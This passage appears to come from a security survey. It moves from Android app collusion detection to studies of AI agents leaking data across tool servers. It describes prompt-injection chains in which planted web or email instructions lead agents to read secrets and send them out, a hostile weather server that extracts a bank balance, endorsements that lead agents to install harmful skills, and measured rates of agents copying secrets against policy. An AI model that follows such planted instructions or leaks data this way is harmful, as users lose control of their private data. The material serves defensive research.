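Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection*, gave a formal definition. A threat is a set of actions with a required order, such as reading the contacts and then sending a file to the internet. A set of at least two apps colludes if the apps together execute a sequence of actions that meets two conditions:

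- Part of the sequence carries out a known threat, and every app in the set performs at least one action of that threat.
- Part of the sequence is a communication between apps.

Read literally, the first condition excludes an app that only forwards data, like the file server in the notes example, because forwarding is not one of the threat's actions. Blasco and colleagues later included such apps by also counting sending and receiving as contributions. They defined "collusion potential" as the apps' ability to carry out a threat together, whether or not anyone intends it. They chose this weaker notion because the apps' code, like the host's log in the notes example, does not reveal intent.

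### A cheap filter before an expensive analysis

Precise analysis of combined apps is slow. ApkCombiner, a tool that merges two apps into one so that single-app analysers can inspect them, needed about three minutes per pair. At that rate, merging every pair among 30 apps on one phone would take about 22 hours, and merging every pair in a collection of 50,000 apps would take one computer about 7,000 years. Blasco and colleagues therefore designed a fast filter to find sets of apps that could collude, so that slower methods such as taint analysis need to examine only those sets.

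The filter first uses an analysis program to read each app's manifest and code, without running the app, and record its permissions and the channels on which it can send and receive. The channels are intents (Android's standard messages), shared preferences and external storage, a file area that apps share. For an intent, the program traces the name of the message type back through the code, and for shared preferences, it traces the name of the file. The extraction takes about four seconds for an app with 9.5 megabytes of code, and the result can go into a database for reuse.

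The filter then writes these records as facts in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts and rules. One of the test groups has three apps that steal contacts. In simplified notation, its facts are:

```
uses(app7, read_contacts)
send(app7, message_a)
receive(app8, message_a)
send(app8, external_storage)
receive(app9, external_storage)
uses(app9, internet)
```

Next come the rules. Some of them translate permissions into four broad abilities. In Android 4.3, 35 permissions gave access to sensitive information, 12 let an app send information off the phone, 3 could cost the user money and 39 controlled functions of the device. Another rule establishes when two apps can communicate:

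$$\text{send}(A, c) \wedge \text{receive}(B, c) \rightarrow \text{communicate}(A, B, c)$$

That is, app $A$ can pass something to app $B$ if $A$ sends on a channel $c$ and $B$ receives on the same channel. The rule for information theft combines this with the abilities:

$$\text{sensitive}(A) \wedge \text{outside}(B) \wedge \text{communicate}(A, B, c) \rightarrow \text{theft}(A, B)$$

Similar rules cover theft of money and misuse of the phone's services. The program also follows chains of apps. In the example, app 7 can pass data to app 8, and app 8 can pass it to app 9. App 7 can read the contacts and app 9 can reach the internet, so the program reports possible theft. App 8 can do neither, but it is the only link between the other two.

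The filter shows that a path exists, but not that the contacts travel along it. App 7 might send app 8 only a colour setting, and the filter would still flag the set. The slower taint analysis is supposed to resolve this by following the data through the code. In this study, Blasco and colleagues reviewed flagged apps by hand, so they did not test the filter followed by taint analysis.

### Eleven test apps and 50,174 real ones

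Blasco and colleagues first tried the filter on 11 apps they had written. Nine colluded, in three groups, and two were harmless. The filter found all three groups, but also flagged eight combinations of apps that were merely exchanging information. Most of those involved a harmless document viewer or sharing app that used Android's common messages for viewing or sending a file.

The perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on real apps. Asăvoae and colleagues had tested an earlier version on 14 apps, and it also found every colluding group but raised eight false alarms. They pointed out that their test apps communicated only through channels the filter could recognise, so it could not have missed one.

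The larger test used 50,174 apps from Intel Security, which had classed 13,805 as malicious, 13,991 as potentially unwanted and 22,378 as clean. To keep the number of alarms manageable, Blasco and colleagues excluded the busiest channels. They ignored external storage because up to 40% of the apps could read and write there, and the filter could not tell which files each app used. They also ignored more than a thousand message types that only the operating system could send, that belonged to well-known apps such as Facebook, or that served common tasks. These exclusions removed many false alarms, but they also meant the test could miss real collusion. For example, it could not have found the three contact-stealing apps from the small test, because app 8 passes the contacts to app 9 through external storage.

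They then searched for pairs and triples that might leak account details, text messages or contacts. In each of the three classes, at least 70% of the apps had no such potential, so an analyst could set them aside. A query about one of these apps took 30 milliseconds on average, and no search for pairs took longer than 216 milliseconds. The remaining apps could still number in the thousands. Nobody knew which of the real apps colluded, so the run gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate.

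Blasco and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at triples. The stronger one is that an attacker would struggle to get more than three apps onto one phone. The other is that larger colluding sets consist of smaller ones, which is not always true. If four apps form a chain in which the middle two only forward data, no pair or triple among them can complete the theft.

### The MoPlus kit

The search found one group of real apps that worked together. Blasco, Chen and colleagues announced the discovery at a conference in *Wild Android Collusions* (2016), noting that such threats had seemed theoretical for some years. All the apps contained MoPlus, a software development kit from the Chinese company Baidu. Developers add such kits to get ready-made functions, and a kit's code has the same permissions as the app that contains it.

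MoPlus could open a small web server on the phone and accept commands from a remote computer. These commands could report the phone's location, add contacts or, on phones whose owners had removed Android's restrictions, install further apps silently. If a phone had several apps with MoPlus, the copies chose one of them to do this:

1. Each copy calculated a priority for its own app. An app that could read the contacts got a higher priority, and one that came preinstalled with the system got a higher one still.
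2. Each copy saved its priority in a shared preferences file that other apps could read.
3. Each copy read the other files and sent a start message to the app with the highest priority, which then ran the web server.

The apps did coordinate, and as far as Blasco and colleagues knew, this was the first such case found outside a laboratory. The coordination gave the attacker the best available set of permissions on each phone. But each app was harmful on its own because it contained the entire kit, so an inspector could have rejected it without examining the others. Security researchers had already identified the kit as malicious in November 2015, before anyone knew that the copies coordinated.

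Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic (2017) described a related threat that is harder to find by inspecting single apps. If two apps include the same advertising library, and one can read the user's location while the other can read the contacts, the library's owner can obtain both. They called this intra-library collusion. The apps' developers need not know about it, or about each other, so different publisher names on two components don't show that different parties control them.

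### More precise methods

Asăvoae and colleagues also tried a statistical filter, which gives a set of apps a higher score the more permissions it has and the rarer those permissions are. Let $y_j$ be 1 if the set has permission $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\lambda_j$ be the estimated frequency of that permission. If permissions occur independently, the probability of the whole combination is

$$P(Y) = \prod_j \lambda_j^{y_j}(1-\lambda_j)^{1-y_j}.$$

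The threat score is $\ln(1/P(Y))$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The filter flags a set of apps if the score exceeds a threshold and the apps can communicate.

This filter caught 114 of 120 colluding pairs of apps and wrongly flagged 7 of 120 non-colluding pairs, so about 94% of its alarms were correct. However, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same pairs, and they warned that the sample might favour the method. On their 14 hand-made apps, the filter found only two of the four colluding groups and raised five false alarms. One group it missed was a pair that stole the user's location. The pair scored too low because it needed few permissions. This is a serious weakness, because attackers split a theft between apps so that each app needs few permissions.

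Model checking can remove some of the false alarms. A model checker explores every state that a description of a program can reach and looks for a forbidden sequence of events. Asăvoae and colleagues described two pairs of apps. In both, the first app read the phone's location and broadcast it, and the second app received it. The second app then published the location on the internet in one pair and published something else in the other. The Prolog filter can't distinguish the pairs because their permissions and channels match. The model checker reported only the pair that leaked the location, and listed the steps of the leak.

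The check took less than a second, but it covered only two pairs of small apps, and the researchers translated the code by hand. Bhandari and colleagues describe a second model-checking method, which its developers tested on eight apps of their own. It handled only intents and did not address the problem of scale. Model checking is therefore a plausible second stage after a filter, but these tests do not show that it can handle ordinary commercial apps.

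### Studies of thousands of apps

MR-Droid made data-flow analysis fast enough for large collections by dividing the work among many computers. It covered 11,996 apps from Google's app store, which formed about 13 million pairs, and ranked the risky pairs by severity so that an analyst could start with the worst. According to Bhandari and colleagues, its developers checked about 200 apps by hand. They reported finding new colluding pairs among the real apps. MR-Droid analyzed only intents and only two apps at a time, so it would have missed data passed through a shared file and any theft that needed a third app.

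*Collusive Data Leak and More* (Bosu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes DIALDroid, a tool that analysed each app and then matched apps that could exchange data. BetaNews reported that the study covered 110,150 apps, and Help Net Security's *Through inter-app data sharing, Android apps can get your data without permission* reported that 100,206 of them came from Google's store. Nextgov's *When Apps Secretly Team Up to Steal Your Data* (2017) reported more than 20,000 leaking pairs.

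That figure may include accidental cases as well as deliberate collusion. DIALDroid looked for apps that send another app's data off the phone and for apps that gain data or abilities they have no permission for, and either can happen by mistake. Daphne Yao, one of the researchers, told a conference that app behaviour could cause a security breach "whether it is intentional or not". Many of the pairs may also never be installed on the same phone. The result shows that dangerous combinations are easy to find in a large collection of apps, but not how many were deliberate.

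Harmless apps communicate so often that permissions alone are a poor guide to collusion. *Android Inter-App Communication* (Wang and Wu, 2018) reports a study of 2,644 benign apps in which permission-based rules raised many false alarms. *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks* (Elish, Cai and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,251 apps and compared its method with permission-based detection on 197 pairs that actually communicated. Its method raised a quarter as many warnings. That is an improvement only if the method still catches the harmful pairs, which a count of warnings doesn't show.

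Reported precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is higher on small collections of test apps. IccTA, a taint analyser, reached 96.6% on two such collections. Bhandari and colleagues add that IccTA needs so much memory to analyse large apps that the computer often hangs.

### How far the comparison with tool servers holds

The Prolog filter takes little work because Android requires developers to declare so much. An app cannot read the contacts without the relevant permission, regardless of its description. A tool server running on the user's machine may have access to everything in the user's account without declaring any of it. A tool's input schema is machine-readable, but it typically specifies only that an input is text, not whether the text is private or where the server will send it. The rest of the description is ordinary prose, which may be vague or false. To use the same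 rules, an analyst must first establish these facts, and the scanners built for tool servers do this in different ways.

The channels differ even more. On Android, the sender and the receiver must use the same message type or the same file, so a filter can discard most pairs. Wang and Wu report that one statistical model gave over 95.1% of potential links between apps less than a 1% chance of being real. But a language model's context connects almost any pair of tool servers. Suppose a user has 30 servers, of which eight can read private data and five others can send data out. A filter that treats the context as a channel will flag all 40 pairs of a reader and a sender. External storage causes the same problem on Android, but Blasco and colleagues could exclude it and still have other channels to examine. Excluding the context would remove most of the collusion there is to detect.

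Agents also make accidental and opportunistic leaks easier. Two phone apps can pass data between them only if one contains code to send it and the other contains code to receive it. A language model can copy text between tools whose developers wrote no such code. Harmful combinations of tool servers could therefore be common even if deliberate collusion is rare on phones.

Bhandari and colleagues describe a rule for phones that rates a message between apps as riskier if no user action, such as pressing a button, triggered it. This signal is weaker for an agent, because a single request can lead to a dozen tool calls that the user did not choose, and a harmful call may follow from the request as naturally as a harmless one.

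Blasco and colleagues note that researchers generally don't count communication between two apps through an outside server as collusion, because the exchange takes place off the phone. But a remote tool server receives data off the user's machine whenever the agent calls it. If one operator runs a calendar server and a contacts server under different names, it can combine the data they receive without any channel on the user's machine. An analyst who looks only for paths between the servers will miss this.

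In other respects, tool servers are easier to monitor than apps. The host already handles every call, whereas XManDroid required changes to Android to get that kind of control. Covert channels such as processor frequency also work only when both components run on the same machine, which remote servers do not.

Some clues about coordination come from how apps are released, rather than from their permissions or message types. Asăvoae and colleagues expected attackers to release colluding apps within a short time of each other, probably in the same store, so that enough people would install the whole set. They suggested comparing upload times, developer accounts and the network addresses used for uploads, and analysing only sets of apps that people had on the same device. A registry of tool servers could collect the same records about its publishers, but it would need data from hosts to learn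 which servers people use together.

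## Controlled experiments: one agent connected to several servers

Researchers can't tell which tool servers will exchange data by reading their code, as they can with phone apps, because the language model copies the data from one server to another. They therefore have to run an agent and watch where the data goes. In a controlled experiment, they also know whether any of the servers is hostile.

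### Honest servers and planted secrets

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to eight honest tool servers. The servers handled files, a code repository, a database, a store of remembered facts, shell commands, a browser, web requests and the time. The agent worked through 147 tasks, such as copying a project or writing a status report, and none contained an attack. Five models made 723 runs each, 3,615 in total.

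The researchers planted traceable strings, called canaries, in the agent's workspace, usually in the format of real passwords or access keys. They were in three of the 39 files, the database and some internal web pages. Software then searched the agent's later tool calls for the same strings. If a canary entered through the browser server and appeared in a call to the database server, the software recorded a transfer without anyone having to judge whether the text was sensitive.

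The agent worked in three kinds of environment:

- The risky environment contained realistic canaries. It had three versions with different canary values, and each model made 387 runs there.
- The benign environment had the same files and tables, but its credentials looked like the dummy keys that developers use for testing. Each model made 147 runs there.
- The hard-negative environment contained a separate set of realistic canaries. Some of its tasks sound sensitive but require no secret, such as reporting how many tables a database has. Each model made 189 runs there.

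The benign environment is a weak control. The labelling rules count every run there as safe, whatever the agent copies, so the reported rate of 0% was guaranteed. The tasks that only sound sensitive do test what the agent copies, and GPT-5.4 copied no canary in 81 runs of them.

GPT-5.4 also did the same 108 riskier tasks with each of two sets of realistic canaries. It copied a canary in 28 tasks with one set and in 22 with the other, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The copying didn't depend on one set of strings. Both sets used the same formats, though, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would treat a secret that looks like ordinary text.

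### When the task requires copying a secret

An agent that copies a secret may only be doing what the user asked. If the user says "Copy everything to project_beta/", the file with the passwords has to go too. Li and colleagues classed a task as requiring the secret if it met three conditions:

1. The request asks for data to be copied as it is.
2. The source contains credentials that the agent cannot separate from the rest without disobeying.
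3. An agent that replaced the credentials with placeholders would fail the task.

In all other tasks, the researchers labelled the transfer of a canary a policy violation, because the agent could have left it out. One such task was to write a handoff document with everything the user's replacement needs to know. They fixed these labels before the first run. Two outsiders later labelled the tasks independently and agreed with each other on 138 of the 147.

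| Model | Policy-violating transfers | Transfers in tasks that required them | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 71.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 100% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 84.1% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 88.9% | 92.2% |

MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks but also had the highest rate of policy-violating transfers, so a more capable agent doesn't necessarily violate policy less often.

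Some of these violations are debatable. Li and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound because requests that don't explicitly ask for copying go into the policy-violating group by default. In one task, the user asks the agent to make sure a database is in sync with a web page listing the team. The page shows each person's access key and the database has a place for keys, so GPT-5.4 copied them across. A conscientious employee might have done the same. In another task, the model put the administrator's email address, which was one of the canaries, into a status report in all three runs. The rates would be lower if only passwords and keys counted as secrets.

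Most transfers also stayed on the user's side. The servers did not include email or cloud storage, and the typical transfer ended in a local file or database. In the notes example, this would mean writing the note into the shared folder rather than uploading it. The signal `external_after_sensitive` appeared in at most three of any model's 387 risky runs. The rates of 11.5% to 41.3% therefore measure how often secrets crossed from one server to another unnecessarily, not how often anyone outside could have read them.

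### Data paths and models

The agent copied secrets far more often on some paths than on others. The table groups the tasks by where the secret starts and where it could go.

| Path | GPT-5.4, policy-violating only | Range across the five models, all transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to local file or database | 66.7% | 66.7–92.3% |
| Configuration file to script | 20.5% | 2.6–33.3% |
| Database to exported file or report | 15.2% | 28.2–61.5% |
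| Sensitive file to shell command | 12.8% | 12.8–41.0% |
| Chain through several systems | 12.5% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Old versions of code to review or audit | 8.3% | 15.4–74.4% |
| File to documentation | 2.6% | 2.6–35.9% |
| File to file | 0% | 30.8–76.9% |
| Secret met by chance during other work | 0% | 0–5.1% |

To compare how much the path and the language model influence transfers, Li and colleagues fitted statistical models to predict which of 1,440 runs had a transfer. The tasks in these runs did not require a secret. Using the path alone gave 62.2% of the improvement in fit from using both the path and the language model, while using the language model alone gave 32.0%. These shares do not prove that the path causes the difference. Each path had its own tasks, so the wording of the requests may account for some of the difference, and nine paths can fit the data more closely than five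 language models because there are more of them.

The path from web pages had the highest rate for every model. Li and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can query a database for names without retrieving the column of keys, but a web page arrives whole, and the model has to remove the secrets itself. When a task asked for a report on system monitoring data, GPT-5.4 copied the page's password and access token in all three runs. With an added instruction to redact such values, it completed the same task three times without copying either.

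In set-level analysis, an analyst could therefore rank the paths that a filter flags. The extremes of the ranking held for all five models, so the analyst could put paths from web pages first without testing each new model. The middle of the ranking varied more between models, with transfers from old versions of code ranging from 15.4% for both GPT models to 74.4% for MiniMax-M2.7.

### Instructions and a guard

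Li and colleagues tested whether instructions to the model would reduce the copying. They wrote a brief reminder about privacy, a set of rules naming the kinds of values to redact, and a detailed explanation with examples of safe output. The table gives the share of risk tasks in one version of the risky environment that had any transfer, including tasks that required one.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniMax-M2.7 |
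|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 47.2% | 50.9% |
| Brief reminder | 19.6% | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| Redaction rules | 4.7% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Detailed explanation | 1.9% | 12.0% | 26.9% |

Across all three versions of the environment, the detailed explanation cut GPT-5.4's policy-violating transfers from 13.9% to 0.3%, and the model completed about as many tasks as before. Adding the explanation takes little effort and is worth doing, but MiniMax-M2.7 still copied canaries in more than a quarter of the tasks. It also depends on the model following the host's text. All the servers here were honest, but a hostile one could put contrary instructions into the same context.

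A guard outside the model avoids that dependence. The researchers' version used taint tracking to block tool calls that would write marked values elsewhere. They piloted it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the path from web pages, using 39 pairs of runs, each with one guarded run and one unguarded run. Canaries reached their destination in 31 runs without the guard and in 20 with it. The agent completed 30 tasks without the guard and 31 with it, but the sample is too small to rule out that the guard interferes with useful work.

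About half the guarded runs still had a transfer. The two sets of runs also took place one after the other and used different versions of the test software, so the guard may not account for the whole difference.

A larger comparison had a much better result, with transfers in 40.1% of 387 runs without the guard and 4.7% with it, but the two sets of runs were three months apart and the task wording had changed in 345 of the 387 pairs. All the remaining transfers were on the path from web pages. Some canaries had entered there through the web request server, whose results the guard did not mark as sensitive. This mistake is easy to make with taint tracking, because one unmarked source is enough to let data through. Li and colleagues had earlier claimed that a simulated guard eliminated unsafe writes for four of the five models, but they withdrew the claim after finding nothing in their records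 that could reproduce it.

Exact matching also misses some disclosures. The software looks for a whole canary or a core of at least ten characters, so it cannot detect a secret that the model has encoded or paraphrased. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 read 150 runs in which the agent had read sensitive data and the software had found nothing. It flagged 12, of which four contained fragments of a secret and eight only named the type of secret or its location. Exact matching seems to have missed little in these runs, but nobody was trying to hide a secret by encoding it.

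### Pairs of harmless skills

*MCPHunt* shows that data crosses between honest components, but it doesn't measure how often a combination does something harmful. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, using agent skills instead of tool servers. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, runs in a simulated environment and counts a trial as harmful only if something in that environment changes, such as a permission or a schedule, not if the model merely describes the change.

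Its test of capability flow has 150 pairs of skills. In each pair, one skill only finds things and the other acts on them. For example, one might list user accounts and the other might change an account's permissions. Nine models tried each pair five times under each of five conditions.

| Condition | Average share of harmful trials |
|---|---|
| Control | 0% |
| Finding skill only | 0% |
| Acting skill only | 1.4% |
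| Both skills, neutral request | 33.6% |
| Both skills, request spells out the steps | 35.9% |

The harm rates for single skills are low largely because of how trials are scored. A trial counts as harmful only if the finding skill identifies a target and the acting skill changes that same target, so one skill alone could hardly ever produce a harmful trial. The useful result is how often an agent with both skills completed the chain. Spelling out the steps made little difference on average, so the models that completed the chain mostly didn't need directions.

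The rates behind this average vary greatly between models. With the neutral request, DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful chain in 91.5% of trials and MiniMax-M2.7 in 75.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed it, and Claude Opus 4.6 did in 1.3% of trials, slightly less often than with the acting skill alone. An analyst who examined only the skills would give a pair the same verdict for every model. That verdict would be right about what the pair makes possible, but it would poorly predict what happens on a particular host.

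The trust-transfer test measured how often an agent installed a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace, with and without an endorsement. The agent saw the skill either with no prior review or after a security-review skill had made it look safe. Across five models with 401 trials each, the average installation rate rose from 1.1% without the endorsement to 83.9% with it. After the endorsement, Claude Opus 4.6 installed the skill in 25.2% of trials, while each of the other four models did so in more than 96%.

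This is strong evidence that agents rely on information from other components, but weaker evidence about sets of harmless parts, because the skill the agent installs is itself harmful and a good scanner might reject it. An inspector could also test the review skill alone by giving it a harmful skill and checking whether it approves.

The authorization confusion test measures whether agents mistake advice for permission. The agents had to approve or reject risky requests in areas such as finance and privacy. Xie and colleagues varied the text the agents read beforehand, none of which gave formal permission, and averaged the results over ten models and 118 cases. The agents approved 15.7% of the risky requests after reading unrelated text, 27.0% after an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% after strongly worded advice from another skill.

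More than half of the increase therefore came from the ordinary description, which involved no second skill. In the 52 cases that also qualified for a test with weakly worded advice, the agents approved 18.4% of requests after that advice and 35.1% after the ordinary description. The wording in the context seems to matter more here than the combination of skills. Kimi-K2 approved 88.4% of risky requests after the strong advice, while GPT-5.4 approved 7.3%, slightly fewer than it did after unrelated text.

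### Following a path and doing harm on it

Xie and colleagues write the risk of a path $\pi$ in a context $h$ as a product:

$$r_\pi(h) = a_\pi(h)\, q_\pi(h)$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the agent follows the path, and $q$ is the probability that harm results if it does. A host can reduce $a$ by asking the user before certain calls, or reduce $q$ by removing sensitive values from the calls it allows.

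Mahapatra's study of sharing labels shows why it helps to measure the two separately. The table shows how often the agent messaged the remote agent in the trials where the customer record had a sharing label.

| Model | Sent a message ($a$) | Messages with at least one field copied word for word ($q$) | Trials with a copied field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 37 | 92.5% |
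| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39 of 40 | 10 of 39 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 of 40 | 5 of 14 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 of 40 | 0 of 25 | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna sent messages about equally often, but Claude copied fields into all of its messages and Luna into about a quarter. Without the label, Claude sent only five messages, so the label mainly changed whether it sent any. Luna sent 36 messages without the label but copied nothing into them, so the label changed what its messages contained. Requiring approval for each message to the remote agent would have interrupted Luna in almost every trial, usually for no benefit. Redacting the messages would have worked better for Luna.

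The study did not establish whether a confidential label protects data. The three GPT-5.6 models copied no fields from records without a label, so adding one could not have reduced copying further. Claude copied fields in one trial with a confidential label and in five without, too few to draw a conclusion. Mahapatra also treats the ten records, not the 40 trials, as the independent cases.

The host's policy allowed only the user or the task to authorise sharing, but the sharing label came from the tool result. An opportunistic attacker who can edit a record, or who runs the server that returns it, may therefore be able to influence whether an agent passes the record on.

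Xie and colleagues also estimate how risk grows with the number of paths. If there are $N$ paths with an average risk of $\bar r$ each, the chance that at least one leads to harm is about

$$R = 1 - (1 - \bar r)^N.$$

An agent with 30 skills has 870 ordered pairs of skills. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm, the formula would give an overall risk of 58%. But the formula treats the paths as independent, and Xie and colleagues offer it only as a way to account for risk. A model that refuses one harmful chain will often refuse similar ones, so harm may be concentrated in a few models. A particular user's risk could therefore be much lower or higher.

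### One hostile server among honest ones

*Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) demonstrated the opportunistic case with a weather server and a banking server. The banking server was legitimate and connected to one researcher's real account. The weather server returned real forecasts, but the researchers had added a tool for sending data out and text describing the user's finances as relevant to weather advice. When the user asked for a forecast, the agent, running in Claude Desktop, read the account balance through the banking server. It then passed the balance and the user's location to the weather server, which sent them to an outside address.

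The weather server didn't need to break any authentication, because the agent already had permission to read the balance. Neither server could have leaked the balance without the other, so the combination is harmful. A per-server scanner still has a reasonable chance of flagging the weather server, because it contained both the outgoing tool and the text about the user's finances, neither of which is needed for a forecast.

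The user could also have stopped the leak, because Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before every tool call, including the one that sent the balance out. The researcher acting as the user accepted each request, and Croce and South assumed that an ordinary user would too. They did not test this assumption on other people, and they acknowledged that a careful user might ask why a weather service needs to send data elsewhere. Users of applications that skip the confirmation would not have this chance. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but it gives no success rate.

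*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested an agent connected to several servers for different kinds of work. The researchers compromised one server by adding a covert logging tool. Across 360 interactions, the agent called this tool on its own initiative 90.7% of the time. The tool captured all of the banking operations that the agent carried out through another server. Because the agent itself passed the data to the logging tool, the attacker did not need a separate trick for each honest server.

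From this, the researchers derive a "weakest-link property", meaning that the least secure connected server limits the confidentiality of all the data an agent can access. This is a sensible assumption for a host that lets any tool result flow into any call, but it doesn't hold for one that keeps banking results out of calls to unrelated servers, however insecure those servers are. Later tests of information-flow enforcement examine how well hosts can do this.

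Not every hostile message works. In an earlier experiment, Mahapatra had a remote agent falsely claim that a state-changing action already had approval. None of four models requested such an action in 159 trials with the claim or in 160 trials without it, so the result is not evidence that the models resisted the claim. The claim did have a milder effect on Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped without doing anything in 25% of its trials with the claim, compared with 95% without it. With the claim, it often made a read-only diagnostic call instead.

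The ASSET Research Group reported that, in its tests, average compliance with a hostile request across eleven models rose from 42% to 82% when the request was split in two (The Hacker News, August 2026).

### Why a leak does not prove collusion

In *MCPHunt*, secrets crossed between servers although nobody had attacked anything. An investigator who finds a user's password in a call to an unrelated server therefore cannot conclude that the servers were working together, or even that one of them was hostile. How much the discovery should count depends on how often the same thing happens with honest servers. By Bayes' rule,

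$$\frac{P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flow})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{flow})} = \frac{P(\text{flow} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{flow} \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

As a rough illustration, suppose that one set of servers in a hundred contains a hostile server, and that flows occur at the ICML study's rate of 90.7% with a hostile server and at GPT-5.4's *MCPHunt* rate of 13.5% with honest ones. A flow is then about 6.7 times as likely with a hostile server, so finding one raises the probability of hostility from 1% to about 6%. With MiniMax-M2.7's rate of 41.3%, the probability rises only to about 2%. The two studies used different tasks and counted different events, so these are not estimates for real hosts. Ordinary workspaces may also contain fewer exposed secrets than the test environment, which would make a flow stronger evidence. Even so,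 a flow that often happens by accident is weak evidence of an attack, and the presence of one hostile server does not establish collusion.

An investigator learns more from the purpose of the flow. When GPT-5.4 copied keys from the team page into the database, it put them where the user had asked it to put data. In Croce and South's demonstration, the bank balance went to a weather service, though the user had asked only for a forecast. Someone who controls several servers can avoid this mismatch by choosing servers that people normally use together, such as a notes server and a backup server, since users would expect their notes to be sent to the backup.

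None of these experiments included two hostile servers working together. The pairs in SCR-Bench come closest because one team designed both skills in each pair, but the skills had to look harmless and the researchers had no victim to deceive. There is therefore no measured rate for colluding servers, and no experiment has compared their traffic with that of honest servers doing the same work.

An investigator can borrow the experimenters' method and change one component at a time. In the notes example, the investigator would rewrite the backup server's description in plain terms and repeat the user's request many times. If the agent saves the note in the shared folder as often as before, the original description probably wasn't the cause. If the agent saves it there much less often, the description was influencing the agent, but the investigator would still have to find out why the developer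 wrote it that way.

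## Surveys and incidents: harmful combinations among published servers

In the controlled experiments, researchers decided which servers to connect. Ordinary users' exposure to harmful combinations depends on what the public catalogues contain and which servers people install together. Researchers have counted the contents of the catalogues but know much less about which servers people combine.

### Capabilities in 1,360 public servers

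Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, counted the published tools that an attacker could use to steal data through honest servers. In the attack they studied, a web page or email contains instructions telling the agent to read private data and send it to the attacker. The agent needs a tool that takes in outside content, one that reaches private data and one that sends data out, which are the elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. The count had three stages:

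1. Software collected servers from two catalogues, PulseMCP and MCP Market, and from a public list named Awesome MCP Servers. It kept only those that a user can download and start with one command. This gave 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools.
2. A language model read each tool's name, description and input schema, and labelled the tools that seemed to have any of the three capabilities. Three people checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote, which left 5,666 tools.
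3. An agent in the code editor Cursor called each of these tools, with fake secrets planted where possible. After another check by a language model and the three reviewers, 1,062 tools remained, or 8.7% of the total.

| Capability | Tools | Servers | Category with the highest share of such servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside content | 487 | 128 | Social media (27.8%) |
| Reaches private data | 406 | 155 | Development and testing (29.1%) |
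| Sends data out | 190 | 96 | Communication and email (37.0%) |
| All three | 2 | 2 | |

A per-server scanner that rejected any server with the full trifecta would reject two servers and pass the other 1,358. But there are about 1.9 million ways to choose one server for each capability (128 × 155 × 96). Ten servers picked at random from the 1,360 would have about a 21% chance of covering all three capabilities, and 30 would have about an 82% chance. Real users don't pick at random, and someone who connects an agent to email has already given it a way to send data out.

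Avoiding a risky category doesn't help much either, because in 11 of the 14 named categories the servers together supply all three capabilities. Zhao, Hou and colleagues give the figure as 90.5% of categories, but that matches the share of category-capability pairs that occur at least once in their results (38 of 42).

The labels are probably good, but they are not independent of the language model. The reviewers worked from its summary and reasoning, with the original description for reference, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes.

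### From a possible combination to a leak

These counts are an upper bound on the danger from this attack, because a combination causes harm only if someone installs the servers together, the agent uses them together, and an attacker exploits them.

The survey has no data on which servers people install together. *MCP-Eco* (2026) could supply some, since its dataset contains 9,200 server declarations from software projects and records which servers each project combines. It lists the analysis of these combinations as future research.

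Zhao, Hou and colleagues tested whether an agent would use the tools together. They built ten chains of three tools, nine of them by randomly combining popular tools from different servers. In each trial, the user made a routine request in Cursor that led the agent to read outside content, such as a web page or an email, containing the attacker's instructions. The agent ran without asking for approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data in at least one of their ten trials, but only 36 of the 100 trials resulted in a leak.

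The most successful chain combined a web fetcher, the official filesystem server and Gmail, and it leaked data in eight of ten trials. One chain, which ended in a tool that creates folders for a record collection on the music site Discogs, never worked. The researchers concluded that an agent is less likely to combine tools whose purposes have little to do with each other. Many of the 1.9 million combinations may be just as poorly matched.

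Leak rates also varied by model. The researchers repeated the web, file and Gmail chain in five host applications with three wordings of the attack. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 trials each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 trials and DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60. These models date from 2025, so the rates don't apply to current ones, but the experiments on skills found a similarly wide spread between models. None of the trials included human approval, which would have stopped some of the leaks. Zhao, Hou and colleagues cite usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let their agents run without approving each call.

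The counts don't set an upper bound on the danger from other servers or other kinds of leak. About 30% of the servers need hard-to-obtain accounts with outside services, so some of the 4,604 tools that dropped out in the live test may work for users who have those accounts. The survey also left out servers that run only remotely. *Rethinking MCP Security* later collected 64,611 unique servers, nearly 50 times as many as the survey.

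The three labels also leave out tools that only connect a source to a sink, like `write_file` in the notes example. And an accidental leak requires only a tool that reaches private data and one that sends data out, with no outside content, because nobody has to plant instructions.

### What catalogues check

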